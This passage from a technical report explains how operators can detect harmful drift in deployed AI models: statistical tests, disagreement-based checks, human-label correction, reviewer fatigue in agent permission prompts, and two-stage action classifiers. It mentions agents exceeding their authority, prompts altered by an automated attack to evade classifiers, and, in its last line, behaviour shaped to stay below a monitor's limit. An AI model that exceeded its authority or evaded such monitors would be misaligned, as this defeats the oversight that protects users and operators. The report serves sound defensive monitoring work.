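Creative writing prompts caused most of the false alarms. Leong filtered out the 62% of them that DeBERTa had scored above 0.5. The rest scored low, but their scores still differed enough from the reference for the KS test to detect. Real users would also send harmless story prompts like the ones Leong removed, so the false alarm rate on live traffic could be higher than 23.4%.

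Recalibrating to a higher limit makes harmful changes harder to detect, and the new limit allows only for the variety in the calibration sample. If a company later adds a feature that attracts a new kind of harmless request, the false alarms can return.

In the run that produced these KS figures, the CUSUM's false alarm rate rose to nearly 100%, but Leong's second run contradicted that result. An operator should therefore test a CUSUM on representative harmless traffic before relying on its alarms.

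### Tying the alarm to harm

Researchers who monitor ordinary prediction models also face false alarms, because many changes in the data don't make the predictions worse. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) simulated 7,273 changes in data such as house prices and credit records. Given the true errors, one test found a higher average error in 17% of cases, and another found more large errors in 41%. If a detector had flagged every change, most of its alarms would have been false.

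True errors are rarely available in live use, so the team trained a second model to estimate them. The estimates explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the true errors, but they were good enough to separate large errors from small ones. A monitor that counted cases above a cutoff detected 83% of harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. A monitor that averaged the estimated errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

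For harm scores, this suggests a trade-off. The mean responds quickly to a general rise, but it also responds when the scores of harmless outputs rise slightly from very low levels. Counting the scores above a cutoff avoids this problem, provided someone has used labeled examples to choose the cutoff. The counting method's guarantee also requires that harmless outputs above the cutoff don't become more common, and a surge of creative writing could break that condition.

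*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) instead uses disagreement between versions of a model. Its method, D3M, trains a model with a range of plausible weights in its last layer, draws many versions from that range, and finds the one that disagrees most often with the main model. The versions mostly agree on familiar data, so unusually high disagreement suggests the model has become unreliable.

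The team tested D3M on hospital records, with a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. The model's performance hardly fell on patients admitted after the training period, and D3M raised few alarms. Methods that look for any change raised more. When the team trained the model on adults aged up to 52 and then added patients from other age groups, performance dropped and all the methods detected it. D3M's detection rate varied widely with small samples. On heart-disease data with 50 patients per check, it detected the change 69% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs.

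D3M would be most useful for checking the safety classifier itself. Disagreement between versions of a classifier can show that it has become unreliable, but not that the model it monitors has become more harmful.

### Using a few human labels

A more direct solution is to have people label a small share of outputs. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine those labels with a larger number from a judge model. Applied to harm, the estimate would be

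$$\text{judge's rate on unread outputs} + (\text{people's rate} - \text{judge's rate on the outputs people read}).$$

Suppose the judge flags 6% of 15,000 unread outputs as harmful. On another 1,000 outputs, it also flags 6%, but human reviewers label 4% harmful. The judge's rate is 2 percentage points too high on those outputs, so the corrected estimate for the unread ones is 6% − 2% = 4%. On average, this correction removes the judge's bias even if the judge is inaccurate, but a more accurate judge makes the estimate more precise.

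The monitor raises an alarm when there is strong statistical evidence that the average error since launch exceeds its original level by more than a set tolerance. So even a large change shouldn't trigger it if the change is harmless. In a question-answering test with a small language model, the false alarm rate stayed below the 15% target over the whole run.

The drawback is that the alarm comes late. The model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its average error passed the limit at step 280, but the alarm didn't come until about step 500. By then the monitor had used about 500 true labels and 7,500 judged answers. With true labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530, so the judge saved little time. With GPT-4.1, the best judge tested, the alarm came at about step 450.

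Averaging since launch also makes the monitor slower to detect a change the longer it has run. If the change in this test happened all at once and then held steady, the same change after 2,000 quiet steps would take 800 steps to push the average over the limit, instead of 80. An operator could start a new average at each model update, but every restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

### How well people review alarms

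Human review helps only if the reviewers pay attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who used a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the command in one request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

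Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is strong evidence that attention declines. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, though, because testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early on. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful, and Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its own product.

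In normal use, people approve 97% of such requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The comparison isn't exact, because plans give people more to disagree with, but it suggests that reviewers do better with a few substantial cases than with many routine ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that reviewers who mostly approve may eventually lose the skills to spot problems.

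In theory, more review can even reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. The reviewer let through 57% of dangerous actions when the system sent every action for review, but 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64%. This result follows from the assumed decline, and Anthropic's testers were far less reliable at the start than the simulated reviewer.

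Reviewers may also disagree about which alarms are false. Turan had a language model play three reviewer roles and judge 125 agent actions in each. It called 45 of the actions safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic role. People might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers, but an operator should define a false alarm in writing before measuring how often false alarms occur.

### Joining several detectors

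An operator might run several detectors and raise an alarm if any of them fires. If detector $i$ has a false alarm rate of $\phi_i$ and the detectors' errors are independent, the combined rate is

$$1 - \prod_i (1-\phi_i).$$

If three detectors each have a 5% chance of a false alarm per week and their errors are independent, at least one will give a false alarm in 14.3% of weeks. If their errors aren't independent, the combined rate can be anywhere from 5%, when all three always give false alarms in the same weeks, to 15%, when no two ever do.

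The operator can divide the 5% among the three detectors, giving each 1.67%, as with a known number of repeated checks. This works whether or not the detectors' errors are independent, but it makes each detector less sensitive. For example, a test on the mean needs 43% more outputs to keep an 80% chance of detecting a rise.

Adding detectors brings diminishing returns. Leong took 49 prompts that an automated attack had altered until one classifier scored them as safe, and checked whether other classifiers scored them differently. The best single classifier caught 46 of the attacks and the best pair caught 48, but adding a third caught no more. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused only 6 commands that the classifier had allowed, so combining the two would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

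Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms, but the pair misses any change that either one misses. If their errors are independent, two detectors with 5% false alarm rates will both give a false alarm only 0.25% of the time. A KS test and a CUSUM that use the same scores may both respond to a harmless change of topic, so their agreement doesn't show that a change is harmful. Agreement between two different graders is better evidence of harm.

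### Setting the limit from costs

Suppose an investigation costs $I$, a missed case costs $M$, and an alarm has probability $p$ of being correct. If an investigation always finds the truth, it is worthwhile when

$$pM > I.$$

At a 1% drift rate, 7.5% of SafetyDrift's alarms would be correct, so they would be worth investigating if missing a real case is more than about 13 times as bad as investigating an alarm. If reviewers recognize only 13.6% of real cases, as in Anthropic's experiment, a miss has to be about 98 times as bad.

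Turan assigned a penalty of 50 to letting a very dangerous action through and a penalty of 1 to stopping a safe one. On the 125 test actions, sending nearly everything to a person gave the lowest penalty. But 83 of those actions needed approval or blocking, so there were few safe ones to interrupt. If dangerous actions were much rarer and the penalties stayed the same, a higher limit would probably do better.

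For a monitor that runs continuously, delay has a cost too. Let $\gamma$ be the average number of outputs between false alarms, $\nu$ the chance that drift begins at any given output, and $c$ the average cost of each output between the start of drift and the alarm. As the section on trends explained, the best possible delay is about $\ln\gamma / D$, where $D$ is the evidence per output. The average cost per output is then

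$$\frac{I}{\gamma} + \nu c\,\frac{\ln \gamma}{D},$$

which is lowest at

$$\gamma = \frac{I D}{\nu c}.$$

Suppose an investigation costs $500, drift begins once per 100,000 outputs, and each drifted output costs $1. The drift raises scores by 0.2 standard deviations, so $D = 0.2^2/2 = 0.02$. The best setting is then one false alarm per million outputs.

| Outputs between false alarms | Detection delay (outputs) | Cost of false alarms per million outputs | Cost of delay per million outputs |
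|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 461 | $50,000 | $4,605 |
| 1,000,000 | 691 | $500 | $6,908 |
| 100,000,000 | 921 | $5 | $9,210 |

Making false alarms 100 times too frequent multiplies the total cost by more than seven, while making them 100 times too rare adds only about a quarter, because delay grows with the logarithm of $\gamma$. When the right value of $\gamma$ is uncertain, it is therefore safer to set it somewhat too high than too low. This applies only to lasting drift, because if $\gamma$ is too high, a shorter harmful episode can end before the alarm.

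The formula also shows that when a false alarm does little harm, the best limit is lower and the monitor can react sooner. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that gives a blocked agent the reason and lets it try a safer approach, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. The system stops for human input only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

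### A sensitive check, then a specific one

The same system checks risky actions in two stages. First, a classifier answers yes or no without reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model reasons about it before deciding again. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its authority.

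| | Harmless actions flagged | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, about 1% of the first stage's alarms are correct, compared with 17% after both stages. The second stage removes 95% of the false alarms but also loses 11% of the correct ones. It runs on fewer than a tenth of the actions the classifier checks, so it adds little computation. The miss rate is uncertain (roughly 9% to 30% with 95% confidence) because it comes from few cases.

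A drift monitor can follow the same pattern, but each later stage should rule out a different harmless explanation:

1. Run a sensitive CUSUM on the raw scores of all outputs.
2. After an alarm, rescore stored outputs to see whether the classifier has changed.
3. Give the current and reference versions of the model the same fixed prompts, to exclude a change in what users ask.
4. Have people compare outputs from both versions without knowing which is which.

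If the fixed prompts show no difference, users may be asking different things. Some of their new requests may be getting harmful answers, so someone should also read a sample of the live traffic.

The operator needs about 280 outputs from each version to distinguish a 5% harm rate from a 1% rate with 80% power. That is a lot of reading for one person, given how far the testers' attention fell after 50 requests. The operator can divide the work among several people and include some outputs already known to be harmful, to measure how many the readers miss.

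### How the approaches compare

Distribution statistics and trend monitoring usually take a continuous proxy as input, so an operator often needs more than one approach. In the table, "continuous proxies" means comparing two model versions' average grades on the same prompts.

| | Continuous proxies | Distribution statistics | Trend monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it detects first | A general rise in harm after an update or fine-tune | A large change in the shape of the scores or, with embeddings, in topics | A small rise that lasts, or a low mixing rate |
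| What it misses | Harm the grader doesn't recognize, and rare bad outputs that barely move the average | Low mixing rates, unless the windows are very large | Brief episodes, and slow drift that a rolling reference absorbs |
| Main source of false alarms | Changes in writing style, or in the grader | Harmless changes in topics and users | A reference that doesn't match normal traffic, and scores that depend on one another |
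| Data needed | Dozens to thousands of prompts, answered by both versions | Two samples, from hundreds to tens of thousands of outputs each | A large reference sample and a continuous stream of scores |
| Access needed | Text from both versions; internal readings also need the weights | Scores or embeddings of live outputs | Scores of live outputs, in order |

With any of these approaches, someone who knows how a monitor works may shape behavior to stay below its limit.
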